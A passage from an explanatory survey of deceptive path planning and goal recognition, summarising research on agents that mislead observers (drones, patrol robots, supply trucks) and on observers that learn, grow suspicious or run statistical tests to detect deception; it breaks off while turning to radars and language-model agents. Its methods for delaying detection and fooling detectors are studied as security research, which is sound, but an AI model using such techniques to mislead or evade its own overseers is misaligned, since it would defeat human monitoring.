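Dragan and colleagues found that their robot's best trick stopped working on people who had seen it before. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Shiyue Cao and colleagues study the same problem with an observer that retrains itself. An agent makes 400 trips across a map with five candidate goals. Each trip has four steps:

1. The agent travels to its goal.
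2. The observer sees the first 40% to 60% of the path and gives each goal a probability.
3. The agent receives these probabilities and adjusts its policy.
4. The observer receives the full path and the true goal, and adjusts its recogniser to make the true goal more likely for a path like this one.

The observer is a neural network that reads the agent's coordinates one step at a time. Cao and colleagues trained it on honest shortest paths before the first trip, so it initially treats paths as honest.

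The agent loses reward for every step and earns a bonus when it reaches its true goal. The bonus is (1 − P(true goal)) times the value of the goal. If the goal is worth 100, the agent earns 80 when the observer gave it a probability of 0.2, and only 10 when the observer gave it 0.9. A further penalty grows as the observer's beliefs move away from equal probability for all five goals. The bonus is highest when the observer rules out the true goal, but the penalty is lowest when the observer gives it a probability of one in five.

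An agent that updates its policy after every trip is always responding to what the observer believed on the last trip, so each change helps only until the observer learns it. Suppose the drone on the grid steps left on its way to A, which is on the right. After a few trips, the observer learns that a step left means A. The drone then finds that a step right would have fooled this observer and switches, but the observer learns from that trip too.

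### The two-level planner

Cao and colleagues try to get ahead of the observer by also adjusting the policy from which the agent starts:

1. Start with policy parameters θ.
2. Make M trips and adjust the parameters after each one. The main tests use M = 2.
3. Measure how well the adjusted policy deceives the observer, who has also been learning.
4. Change θ in the direction that would have improved this result, then go back to step 2.

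The aim is to find a starting policy that remains deceptive after both sides have adapted. The method borrows from meta-learning, which usually prepares a model to learn many tasks quickly.

Cao and colleagues tested the planner on grids of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 cells, running each experiment with 100 random seeds. They compared it with an honest agent, a reactive agent that updates only after each trip, the ambiguity model, and Lewis and Miller's later version of that model. The ambiguity model did well at first because the observer had seen few deceptive paths. But it kept taking much the same route, which the observer learned to recognise.

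Over successive trips, the observer got better at inferring the goals of all four alternatives to the two-level planner, and by the last trip it identified them early in the path. The two-level planner kept the observer's belief in the true goal lowest throughout, but its paths were slightly longer. Its routes also kept changing, while the reactive agent's stayed close together.

The planner did best with an intermediate number of trips, M, between changes to the starting policy. With M = 1, it did about as well as the reactive agent, and with very large values of M, the starting policy changed too slowly.

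### The pursuit test

The observer's belief matters to the agent mainly because an adversary may act on it. Cao and colleagues therefore added a pirate that takes the shortest path to whichever goal the observer rates most likely. The pirate and the agent move at the same speed and start from random positions. The researchers tested the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 trips, with no further learning, and ran 100 trials for each combination.

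The pirate caught every type of agent more often as the number of earlier trips rose. Its capture rate was lowest, and rose most slowly, against the two-level planner, but an operator can expect that planner's protection to weaken over repeated trips too.

### Does the planner anticipate the observer?

Cao and colleagues explain the planner's advantage by proving that it anticipates what the observer will learn. The proof divides the effect of changing θ, which sets the agent's starting policy, into two parts. The first is the effect on the agent's adapted policy. The second is the effect on the observer, which learns from different paths when the starting policy changes, and the planner's anticipation depends on this part.

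However, the paper's update rule for the planner includes only the effect on the agent's own policy, and the software simplifies even that by dropping second-order terms. To calculate the effect on the observer, the agent would need to know how the observer's network changes during training, but it receives only the final probabilities. The proof also uses M = 1, the setting where the planner did no better than the reactive agent. The experiments therefore support the two-level method but not this explanation for its success. The planner may do better simply because its routes vary more.

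Both sides get generous feedback. No real adversary would send the agent its exact probabilities after every trip. The operator might see where the adversary sent its people, but that would reveal at most the adversary's first choice. The adversary's feedback is easier to get, since anyone who sees where the agent stops knows its goal.

In other ways the observer is weak. After each trip it makes one small adjustment based only on that trip, whereas a real adversary could keep all 400 recordings and retrain on the whole set.

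It is also unclear how often the true goal changes. In one passage of the paper, the goal is drawn at random before every trip, but in another, the start and goal are drawn once for the whole experiment. The agent's network receives only the agent's position, which suggests that the goal stays fixed, since the agent would otherwise not know where to go. If the goal is fixed, an adversary could predict it correctly on every later trip by remembering the first destination, and the results would show only that the adversary's particular network learns slowly.

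### An observer who expects a trick

A suspicious observer doesn't need 400 trips. Suppose it thinks that, with probability s, the drone is heading for its decoy and not its goal. As before, A and B are equally likely at first and α = 1. A step left, towards B, would lower a trusting observer's belief in A to 0.12. An observer who was sure of a trick would reverse the inference and raise it to 0.88. In between, the belief is

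P(A | step left) = 0.88 · s + 0.12 · (1 − s)

The table shows the observer's belief in the true goal, A, after each possible first step:

| Suspicion (s) | Right, towards A | Up the centre line | Left, towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Exaggeration works only while the observer thinks deception is less than 50% likely. Above that, exaggeration reveals the goal, and the honest route misleads the observer instead. Flying up the centre line hides the goal equally well from every observer in the table, so it is the safer choice when the planner doesn't know how suspicious the observer is.

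Other errors in the planner's model do less damage. A wrong value for α changes the size of the effect but not its direction, so a trusting observer still favours B after a step left. An error about the observer's prior belief can matter more, because an observer who was already 90% sure of A would still give it a 55% probability after the step left.

### Can an agent mislead an observer who knows its policy?

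An observer who knows the agent's policy does not need to guess at s. It can work out how often the agent would take the observed path for each goal and apply Bayes' rule. No policy can mislead this observer on average, for the following reason:

1. Take any path, and let b₁, …, b_M be the observer's beliefs in the M goals after seeing it. Because the observer knows the policy and how often each goal occurs, goal i really is the true one on a share bᵢ of the trips that follow this path.
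2. On those trips, the observer's belief in the true goal is bᵢ. Its average belief in the true goal, over all trips that follow this path, is therefore b₁² + … + b_M².
3. The beliefs add up to 1, so this sum is at least 1/M. It equals 1/M only when all the goals look equally likely.

With two goals, the average belief in the true goal can't fall below 0.5 if the observer correctly understands how the agent plans, so the best the agent can do is hide its goal. The drone lowers that belief to 0.12 by stepping left only because the observer is wrong about how it plans.

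### Deception-aware attacks on the anti-reward method

Chirra and colleagues tested their anti-reward method against two attacks by an observer who knows that the agent deliberately visits unimportant states. The observer clusters the states the agent visits, assuming that each cluster contains either the valuable states or the misleading ones, and then applies IRL to a single cluster. In one attack it picks the cluster at random, and in the other it picks the one where the agent spends the most time.

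Chirra and colleagues tried each attack in only two of their four environments. They tested the most-visited cluster attack in the four rooms and FrozenLake, and the random cluster attack in random MDPs and the company network. Both attacks recovered worse reward functions than ordinary IRL did. Chirra and colleagues conclude that ordinary IRL is the observer's best strategy even when the observer knows about the deception. They argue that the agent has to collect a minimum return, so its behaviour must still contain some evidence of what it values.

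The conclusion is too strong, because neither attack uses much knowledge of the method. An observer who knew the exact algorithm could run it on many candidate reward functions and see which ones reproduce the agent's behaviour.

In the earlier example, an agent chooses among options worth 1, 2 and 3. Under the occupancy-based version with a minimum average of 2.5, it chooses the best option 75% of the time and the worst 25% of the time. With a minimum of 1.5, these shares are reversed, and ordinary IRL would wrongly rank the worst option as the best. But in both cases, an observer who knows the method can tell that the option never chosen is the middle one. If the observer also knows whether the minimum is above or below 2, it can tell which of the other two is best, but if the minimum is exactly 2, it can't.

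Chirra and colleagues did not test such an observer. They suggest mixing several policies, which would make the observer's task harder because it would have to consider every anti-reward the agent might have used. They call for research on IRL from deceptive behaviour, and there still seems to be no practical method for large problems.

### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) built an observer of this kind for a very small problem. A buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it while a seller watches. The seller then sets prices for both fruits, and the buyer purchases one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

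The researchers gave the two sides increasingly deep models of each other:

- A naive buyer picks the fruit with the higher value after subtracting the walk. If it walks 8 steps to an apple when an orange is 2 steps away, it must value the apple at about 8 or more, so the seller can charge just under 8.
- A deceptive buyer anticipates this. When an apple is within about 2 steps, it takes the apple even if it prefers oranges, so that the seller will charge less for oranges.
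- A sceptical seller uses the deceptive buyer's policy in Bayes' rule. It ignores the choice of a very close apple and charges the same for both fruits. But it treats a long walk to an apple as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples.
- A buyer who anticipates the sceptical seller has little room left to deceive, and can try only small tricks when the fruits are about equally far away.

The sceptical seller gives less weight to behaviour that would be easier to fake. On the grid, a step left adds only two steps to the drone's trip, so a sceptical observer would give it little weight. Flying all the way to B doubles the trip and would be more convincing. An agent can therefore still influence a sceptical observer, but doing so takes more effort.

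This reasoning quickly comes to require a lot of computation. According to Alon and colleagues, an agent that reasons k levels deep about an opponent with m possible models has to solve mᵏ planning problems. With ten models and three levels, that is 1,000 problems, each of which may be hard by itself.

Too much suspicion also hurts the observer. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) describes simulated agents so cautious that they see trickery in an honest partner's behaviour and lose reward. The same error appears in the bottom row of the suspicion table, where the observer sees a drone fly straight towards A and is 88% sure that its goal is B.

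### Noticing deception without understanding it

An observer can also protect itself without a model of the deceiver. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a parasite that looks like an ant and enters a colony to steal food. The guards may not see through its disguise, but they can notice that it eats and doesn't work.

They demonstrate the idea with a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offers to divide one unit of money, and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing for that round. The receiver believes the sender either bargains or makes random offers. A deceptive sender opens with a high offer, which a bargainer would be unlikely to make, so the receiver decides the offers are random. Rejecting a random offer can't improve the next one, so the receiver accepts whatever it is offered, and the sender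 cuts its offers sharply.

Bayes' rule doesn't help the receiver here. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers, so every sequence of offers fits the random hypothesis equally well. In the simulations, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

The receiver can still compare what it gets with what it should expect. The chance of a random sender making 11 offers in a row of 0.2 or less is (3/11)¹¹, or under one in a million. Alon and colleagues add a detector for such mismatches. When it finds one, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy, such as leaving the game. The detector led to more equal outcomes in this game and in a second, zero-sum game. A more sophisticated deceiver could plan around the detector, but would have less freedom to exploit the receiver.

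Poachers can make the same kind of check. If they lay snares on the ridge for a month and catch nothing, they know something is wrong with their conclusion, even if they don't know how the patrols misled them. None of the reward-hiding methods described earlier prevents this, because they account only for what the observer infers from the agent's behaviour, not for what the observer finds when acting on that inference.

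### Observers who cling to a first impression

People can also be easier to deceive than the standard models predict. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) models an observer with the human weaknesses of confirmation bias, limited attention and fading memory.

To represent confirmation bias, they change the detour formula in two ways. The observer's belief after each step becomes its prior for the next, and the observer gives more weight to steps that confirm what it already thinks. If d is distance and F is the goal it currently favours, the new belief is

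P_new(G) ∝ P_old(G) · exp(−c · detour(G))

where c = exp(d(previous place, F) − d(current place, F) − d(previous place, current place))

The weight c is 1 when the latest step leads efficiently towards F, and smaller otherwise. On the grid, a step directly away from F has a weight of e⁻² ≈ 0.14.

The next table follows the drone as it flies one step left, four up and five right to A. It gives the belief in A for an observer who starts afresh at each step, for one who carries beliefs forward with c fixed at 1, and for one with the full confirmation bias:

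| Drone's position | Starts afresh | Carries beliefs forward | Full confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 4) | 0.12 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| (0, 4) | 0.50 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| (2, 4) | 0.98 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| (3, 4) | over 0.99 | 0.88 | below 0.01 |
| (4, 4), the goal | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | below 0.01 |

An observer who judges each position afresh begins to suspect that the goal is A as soon as the drone crosses the centre line, four steps from A. An observer who carries beliefs forward doesn't suspect A until the drone is one step away, because it counts the early steps again at each update. With the full bias, the observer still believes the goal is B when the drone has reached A. The distance limit from the earlier sections therefore applies only to an observer who judges each position afresh.

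A real person would see the drone stop at A, so the final row is hard to believe for a human observer. Masters and colleagues present worked examples, not tests on people, but they cite an experiment in which human observers settled on a goal too early and kept believing in it after the evidence went against it.

An agent can also exploit the modelled observer's other two weaknesses, limited attention and fading memory. When several things happen at once, the observer remembers only one, preferring events that are conspicuous and fit a goal it already has in mind. In one example, an agent takes an indirect path to its real goal while staging a second series of events that suggests a decoy goal. The observer remembers only the staged events and becomes about 99% sure that the decoy is the real goal. The observer's memories also fade at each step. If it forgets where the agent started, it measures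 detours from the wrong place, which can make an ordinary path seem to lead to another goal.

The model may also explain why magicians rarely repeat a trick. A spectator who has seen how the trick ends knows to look for the events that lead there, which a first-time spectator has no reason to notice. An adversary who learned the agent's destination on an earlier trip also knows what to look for.

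### How suspicious do people find deceptive behaviour?

In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested people who expected trouble. Thirty participants watched videos of robots in a warehouse and a hospital, and of trucks and planes delivering chemicals. The researchers told them that some robots might be trying to steal boxes or damage a scanner, and that some deliveries might make an explosion possible. Participants could mark an agent as suspicious, then stop it, or declare it safe.

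The deceptive agents used a "shoe-tying" plan, named after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace when the suspect looks round. The agent covers half the remaining distance to its goal, goes off to a random place as if that were its destination, and repeats this until it is close. Other agents kept a dangerous goal and a safe one about equally likely, or loitered near the dangerous goal. The results from 430 trials were as follows:

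| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Steps before suspicion | Distance from nearest dangerous goal at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Ambiguous | 85% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Deceptive | 88% | 30.2 | 11.6 |

Deception hardly reduced the share of dangerous agents that participants eventually caught, but it delayed detection. A deceptive agent took almost twice as many steps as a direct one before participants marked it. Most of the extra steps were detours, though, so they brought it only about three steps closer to its goal. That could be enough for an agent that needs a short head start, but not for one that must remain undetected.

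The study's conditions made participants unusually alert, because they knew that the agents might be dangerous and four of the five types of behaviour led to a dangerous goal. A guard who sees one real threat a year would probably be less vigilant. The study also can't show whether detours look suspicious in themselves, because none of the deceptive agents was heading for a safe goal. This matters to an operator whose agent works in view of an adversary every day, since a strange route could attract attention that an ordinary one would not.

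A suspicious observer can look for evidence that the agent has not disguised. *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze* (Le et al., 2021) used people's actions and gaze to infer their goals as they played games against an observer. In studies with 30 and 40 people, one of its models gave promising results compared with the best earlier method. An observer could similarly watch a drone's camera, which may turn towards the animals while the flight path points elsewhere.

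Masters, Gallagher and colleagues suggest that operators could also exploit suspicion by sending one agent to loiter as a decoy while another goes to the real goal. An observer who expects deception might watch the decoy because it looks deceptive. In the video study, participants watched loitering agents for about eight steps between marking them as suspicious and stopping them, compared with two to four for the other dangerous agents.

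## What changes when the adversary can act on its beliefs?

An adversary that can block a road, set a trap or attack harms the agent through its actions, so its beliefs matter to the agent only when they change those actions. Suppose rangers are driving a truck of supplies to the waterhole, and the poachers can block only one road. The meadow is further along the same road, and the ridge is on another. If the rangers convince the poachers that the truck is going to the meadow, the poachers are wrong about its destination but still block the road it needs, so the deception is worthless. It is harmful if the poachers had first thought the ridge was the most likely destination, because they would otherwise have blocked the ridge road.

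Most of the planners described so far would score this as a success because they measure what the observer believes. The pirate in the pursuit test and the adversary in the network-defence experiment did act on their beliefs, but the agents' planners did not calculate how much harm the attacks would do. *Deception in Differential Games* (Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues, 2024) instead treats deception as a means to a better mission result, and measures it by how it changes the other side's decisions.

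### Two roads and one roadblock

Now suppose that the poachers know where the truck is going but not how it will get there. The northern road takes 2 hours and the southern road 3, and a roadblock adds 4 hours:

| | Poachers block north | Poachers block south |
|---|---|---|
| Truck goes north | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Truck goes south | 3 hours | 7 hours |

If the truck always goes north, poachers who learn this will block the northern road, and the trip will take 6 hours. If the driver tosses a coin, the trip takes 4.5 hours on average whichever road they block. If the poachers block the northern road five times out of eight, the trip also takes 4.5 hours on average whichever road the driver chooses. Neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

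In a Stackelberg game, one side (the leader) commits to a plan, and the other (the follower) learns the plan before responding. A truck that commits to a coin toss still averages 4.5 hours, because the poachers know about the coin but not how it will land. *Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (2026) models network defence this way. The defender leads by setting up decoys and false signals, and the attacker responds to what it sees.

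The truck can beat 4.5 hours only if the poachers misjudge its plan. They will block whichever road they expect will make the trip longer if blocked, which is the northern one if they think the truck is more than 50% likely to go north. For a truck that does go north, lowering their estimate from 90% to 60% saves no time, while lowering it from 51% to 49% saves 4 hours.

### Planning for the damage

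In decision theory, information is worth as much as it improves a decision. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, use this idea to plan against an adversary that can change the map once during the agent's trip, for example by placing an obstacle. For every goal G and intervention i, the planner calculates J(G, i), the cost of the best trip to G after that intervention. The adversary then picks the intervention i* with the highest expected cost:

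i* = the i that maximises Σ_G P(G) · J(G, i)

The agent can minimise either of two quantities. The observer's value of belief is Σ_G P(G) · J(G, i*), the cost the adversary expects to impose. The agent's value of belief is J(true goal, i*), the cost the agent will actually incur.

Suppose the truck is going to the waterhole, and the poachers think it may be going to the meadow. They can block a bridge, which would make the trip to the waterhole take 9 hours and the trip to the meadow 4. Or they can block a mountain pass, which would make the trips take 5 and 6 hours. Their belief in the waterhole affects the result as follows:

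| Belief in the waterhole | Poachers block | Trip the poachers expect | Actual trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Bridge | 8.5 hours | 9 hours |
| 0.5 | Bridge | 6.5 hours | 9 hours |
| 0.3 | Pass | 5.7 hours | 5 hours |
| 0.1 | Pass | 5.9 hours | 5 hours |

When the poachers' belief is 0.5, they do the truck as much harm as if they knew the truth, even though they are as uncertain as they can be and the ambiguity methods from earlier sections would score this as perfect hiding. The truck needs to bring their belief below one third, and gains nothing by lowering it further. The trip the poachers expect is shortest at exactly one third, where they have no reason to prefer either roadblock. Suttle and colleagues therefore liken minimising the observer's value to ambiguity, and minimising the agent's value to exaggeration.

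To find a path, they replace the belief-based cost in Savas and colleagues' linear programs with either quantity. The programs still work because each position has a fixed cost, as before. One formula in the paper gives J the opposite sign, which would make the adversary choose the least damaging intervention. A weakness is that J measures the trip from the start, not from where the agent is when the adversary acts, so a roadblock behind the truck would still count as damaging.

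Suttle and colleagues tested the new method on two grids where the adversary could place one obstacle. The original methods from Savas and colleagues were poor at deception. On the first grid, agents using them nearly always took the shortest path. On the second, those agents made detours towards decoys whose routes the adversary could not obstruct, while agents using the new method ignored those decoys.

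In further tests, each agent followed its plan until the adversary placed the obstacle, then took the shortest remaining route. The tests also included a conservative planner, which prepares for the worst obstacle at every moment, whatever the adversary believes. The results depended heavily on when the adversary acted. The new method worked best when the obstacle appeared in steps 1 to 5 on the first grid and steps 19 to 30 on the second. In these periods, its trips were shorter than the exaggerating agent's and shorter than or similar to the conservative planner's. But the older ambiguity method did better on the second grid after step 26, and the older methods did better on the first grid outside steps 1 to 5.

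Suttle and colleagues define a critical deception window as a period when a small movement changes the adversary's belief a lot and the adversary's choice of obstacle changes the agent's trip a lot. They give no formula for finding these windows in advance, which an operator would need to know when a detour is worth making. The new method's clearest advantage over the conservative planner is that its computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible obstacles. The conservative planner's computation doubles with each one, so 20 obstacles mean about a million combinations. However, the adversary in the new method still does not suspect that the agent's path is meant to deceive it.

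An adversary can also steer an agent without blocking it. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a showroom whose hidden security system controls the automatic doors. A thief believes that the doors open at random, so the system can open the ones that lead to a trap. It has a limited number of moves, because the thief would become suspicious if the doors favored one route too often. In a room with three doors, a particular door would open five times in a row by chance only once in 243 attempts. The system's planner solves an MDP whose states include the number of moves left, to find the policy that minimizes the thief's reward. An agent crossing an adversary's territory could be in the thief's position, and would have reason to watch for such coincidences.

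### An adversary that tests for deception

A sequential hypothesis test compares two explanations as evidence comes in. Suppose an honest drone drifts right on half its steps and a deceptive one on three-quarters of them. Each step to the right multiplies the odds of deception by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each step to the left by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. After eight steps to the right in a row, the odds have risen about 26-fold. The observer stops when the odds are high or low enough to decide.

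Zhou, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*, study an agent that expects such a test. Its task is to keep its velocity close to a planned course with little effort. It can also give its velocity an extra push, β, which does nothing for the task. The adversary compares the hypothesis that β is always 0 with the hypothesis that β follows a pattern u, equal to the agent's position multiplied by a function of time, f(t). If L is the likelihood of the second hypothesis divided by that of the first, then on average

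log L = (1/σ²) · ∫ (u · β − u²/2) dt

where σ is the size of the random disturbances. With no push the result is negative, which favours the honest hypothesis. A push of u/2 makes it zero, and a push of u makes it positive. The agent minimises its task cost minus λ · log L, where λ is the deception weight.

If the adversary concludes that the agent is adding deliberate disturbances, the agent has still succeeded in hiding, because the adversary can't rely on the observed path to infer anything else.

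Zhou and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs at each of four deception weights:

| λ | Task cost | Average log L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −97.0 |
| 0.025 | 0.44 | −87.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | −78.1 |
| 0.075 | 1.32 | −69.6 |

The paper presents this as a trade-off between the task and deception, but the deception would fail at every weight in the table. A log L of −69.6 means that the evidence favours the honest hypothesis by a factor of about 10³⁰. The formula suggests that λ would have to be about 0.3 for the two hypotheses to look equally likely. By a rough calculation, the task cost at that weight would be over 40 times the honest agent's.

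The test is also only the agent's guess about its adversary. L depends on the agent's velocity, which the adversary can't see. The model evaluates L at the end of the run, so the adversary never stops early.

The actual adversary in Zhou and colleagues' game has insiders who can reveal the function f and change it. The adversary is therefore the leader in a Stackelberg game, where it sets f and the agent then plans its best response. If the adversary sets f to 0, the two hypotheses become identical and the agent stops deceiving. Zhou and colleagues prove that, when the deception weight is more than half its permitted maximum, no small change from f = 0 would help the adversary.

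An operator would probably notice if the pattern disappeared, so the adversary also incurs a penalty for moving f away from its original value. In one set of simulations, the deception worked under the original pattern, with a log L of 23.2. The adversary's changes reduced log L to between 0.04 and 5, depending on the type and size of the penalty. When the adversary could change f repeatedly, the agent behaved almost honestly after two rounds. The agent's task cost also fell, so an operator who looked only at performance might welcome the change.

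Zhou and colleagues note that this result depends on the agent accepting every change. It also assumes insiders who know how the agent deceives but not what its task is. An adversary who knows f may not need to change it. At the maximum deception weight, the push equals f(t) times the agent's position. The adversary can see that position, so it can subtract the push and recover the honest movement, apart from noise.

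### Patrols that look stronger than they are

Robots that guard a perimeter may gain more by exaggerating their numbers than by hiding their goals. *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Talmor and Agmon, 2017) studies two ways to do this.

The first works against an intruder who can see only part of the perimeter. Suppose six robots patrol a circuit of 120 segments, moving one segment per step, and the intruder watches 40 of those segments. If the robots were evenly spaced, one would enter the visible stretch every 20 steps. For the six to look like nine, one would have to enter about every 13 steps.

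Talmor and Agmon prove that the robots can't keep this up if they always move in the same direction at the same speed. Each robot takes 120 steps to come round again, so six robots can make only six entries in that time, and the intruder expects nine. If the robots can speed up where nobody is watching, the largest number they can imitate is

k′ = k · N · v / (F + W · v)

where k is the real number of robots, N the length of the circuit, W the visible part, F the rest, and v the top speed in segments per step. At double speed, the six robots can pass for 6 · 240/(80 + 80) = 9.

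Robots that turn round at random can make the patrol look larger without speeding up. A robot that has just left the visible stretch may soon turn back into it, and others wait out of sight at both ends to enter when needed. As with robots that move at double speed, the patrol can never appear twice as large as it is.

The robots must avoid long runs in one direction, because the team would run out of robots to send in. When the random moves would expose the trick, the algorithm changes or reorders a few of them. This preserves the average frequency of turns, but an intruder who kept good records might notice that very long runs never happen. The trick also weakens the rest of the perimeter. To imitate nine robots, the team must keep three of its six robots in the visible stretch at any time instead of two, which leaves three instead of four for the other 80 segments. Talmor and Agmon assume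 that the intruder enters only where he has been watching, and leave the effect on the hidden part to future work.

The second trick adds "scarecrows", robots that look real but have no sensors. Suppose an intruder needs 15 steps to get in. If six real robots patrol a fixed circuit, one passes every 20 steps, so he can enter just behind it and avoid being caught. With two scarecrows added, a robot seems to pass every 15 steps. No moment looks safer than any other, so he picks one at random. Each real robot covers the 15 segments ahead of it, so together they cover 90 of the circuit's 120 segments and catch him 75% of the time. If he learns which robots are fake, he can again enter where no real robot will arrive in time.

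*The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, by Agmon, Sadov and colleagues (2008), notes that random patrols guarantee a minimum chance of catching an intruder who knows everything about the robots. When Talmor and Agmon added scarecrows to a random patrol, the actual chance of catching the intruder was the chance he expected multiplied by the share of robots that were real. With six real robots and two scarecrows, that is three-quarters of what he expected. The patrol's weakest points stay the same, so an intruder who discovers that some robots are fake, but not which ones, has no reason to change his plan. These figures leave out deterrence, which may be the best reason to use scarecrows, because the intruder in the model always attacks, however strong the patrol looks.

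### What a fully informed adversary can still not know

All these tricks depend on the adversary being wrong about how the agent operates. *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) works out what deception can achieve when both sides know the game and play it optimally.

In their game, a defender divides three units between two targets, and an attacker strikes one of them. The defender scores 0 if the attacked target has no units and 1 if it has all three. Suppose it scores 0.5 for one unit and 0.8 for two. If the attacker sees nothing, the defender's best plan is to put two units at a random target and one at the other, which scores (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65 on average.

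Suppose the defender can choose whether to reveal a unit, and the attacker has no other information. The defender might show the single unit at the weaker target to make that target look well guarded. But the attacker can ignore what it sees and toss a coin, so the defender still can't score more than 0.65 and gains nothing from complete control over the attacker's information.

Deception becomes useful when the attacker has sensors of its own. Suppose they detect each hidden unit half the time. If the defender can't influence them, the attacker strikes where it detects nothing, and the defender's score falls to 0.61. If leaving a unit uncamouflaged raises its chance of detection to 90%, the defender can cancel out this advantage:

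1. It leaves both units at the stronger target hidden. The attacker detects at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.
2. It shows the unit at the weaker target 62.5% of the time and hides it otherwise. The attacker detects it with probability 0.625 · 0.9 + 0.375 · 0.5 = 0.75.

A detection is now equally likely at both targets. Even an attacker that knows all these probabilities learns nothing about which target is weaker, so the defender's score returns to 0.65. It can't go higher, because the attacker can always ignore its sensors.

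The same argument applies to any game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An adversary who knows the agent's strategy and responds optimally does at least as well on average as one who sees nothing. The adversary can do worse than that only if it reasons imperfectly. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) reached a similar conclusion with a model inspired by the Allies' feint at Calais before D-Day. In some of the model's main cases, rational players exploit less rational ones but are not fooled themselves.

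### An equilibrium for hidden destinations

In *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, Rostobaya and colleagues found an equilibrium for a game in which an agent heads to one of two possible goals. After each step, the adversary permanently assigns one unit of defence to one of the goals. The agent wants as few units as possible at its true goal by the time it arrives. Both sides know the initial probability that each goal is the true one.

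On a grid, the adversary's equilibrium strategy is simple. It assigns a unit to the likelier goal whenever the agent gets closer to that goal than ever before, and to the other goal at every other step. Suppose the drone from earlier sections is going to A, at (4, 4), and the adversary initially gives A a 40% chance and B, at (−4, 4), a 60% chance. The drone's routes compare as follows:

| Route to A | Steps | Units at A on arrival |
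|---|---|---|
| Right 4, up 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Up 4, right 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Left 1, up 4, right 5 | 10 | 5 |

Flying up the centre line halves the defence at A. Exaggerating towards B worked better on a trusting observer, but now does slightly worse because the drone needs an extra step to come back.

If the drone's goal were B, the likelier goal, no route would help. The number of units at the likelier goal is always at least the agent's starting distance from it. Here that distance is 8, which is also the number of units the drone would face if the adversary knew its goal. Only an agent with the less likely goal gains from deception. Averaged over both goals, the drone faces 0.6 · 8 + 0.4 · 4 = 6.4 units instead of 8.

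On some maps with obstacles, the agent can also hold the adversary's belief at exactly 50% for part of the trip. With the same 60/40 starting odds, an agent bound for the likelier goal leaves the shared route early on one trip in three, so it stays on the route in 0.6 · 2/3 = 40% of all trips. An agent bound for the other goal always stays on the route, which accounts for another 40%. Even an adversary who knows this rule can't tell which goal an agent on the shared route is heading for until the routes split.

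On one 10 × 10 grid, the equilibrium adversary placed 11.4 units at the true goal on average. An adversary that trusted the detour formula placed 11, only slightly fewer, although an agent that planned specifically to exploit that trust might have gained more. Rostobaya and colleagues then tested 200 random 20 × 20 maps at each of several obstacle densities. Against the equilibrium adversary, the equilibrium strategy did best, followed by ambiguous paths and then exaggerated ones.

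As obstacles became denser, the agent gained less from deception on average, but the results varied more from map to map. Some obstacles separate the routes to the two goals early, while others keep them together longer. The method requires exactly two goals and an agent whose moves always have their intended effect. *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, a 2026 paper on players that move continuously, so far offers only candidate equilibrium strategies.

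## Do the methods carry over to radars and language-model agents?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small grids and simulated networks, apart from one test on Manhattan's roads. Radars and language-model agents face the same problem in very different settings. A modern radar adapts to the target it is tracking, and the target can study how it adapts. When a language-model agent does research on the internet, anyone who carries its traffic can see which sites it visits.

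### Testing whether a radar has a goal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a radar that tracks a hostile drone. The drone varies how erratically it moves, and the radar responds by changing how precisely it measures each part of the movement. The drone records these responses to learn the radar's objective, which would let it predict the radar's behaviour and jam it. The drone can choose manoeuvres that provoke informative responses, which a passive observer cannot do.

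The drone's method comes from economics, where revealed-preference tests check whether a shopper's purchases fit a fixed set of tastes. The drone's manoeuvre is a probe, α, which acts like a list of prices. The radar's response, β, lists the precision it "buys" for each part of the movement. Precision is costly because it makes the radar easier to detect or leaves less capacity for other targets. The radar is assumed to solve

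maximise U(β) subject to α · β ≤ 1

where α · β is the total cost, α₁β₁ + α₂β₂ + …, and U is the radar's utility function, which plays the role of a reward function.

Some responses fit no utility function. Suppose the radar answers the probe (1, 2) with (0.2, 0.4) and the probe (2, 1) with (0.4, 0.2). It uses its whole budget of 1 each time, although the other response would have used only 0.8. The two choices therefore imply contradictory preferences between the same two responses.

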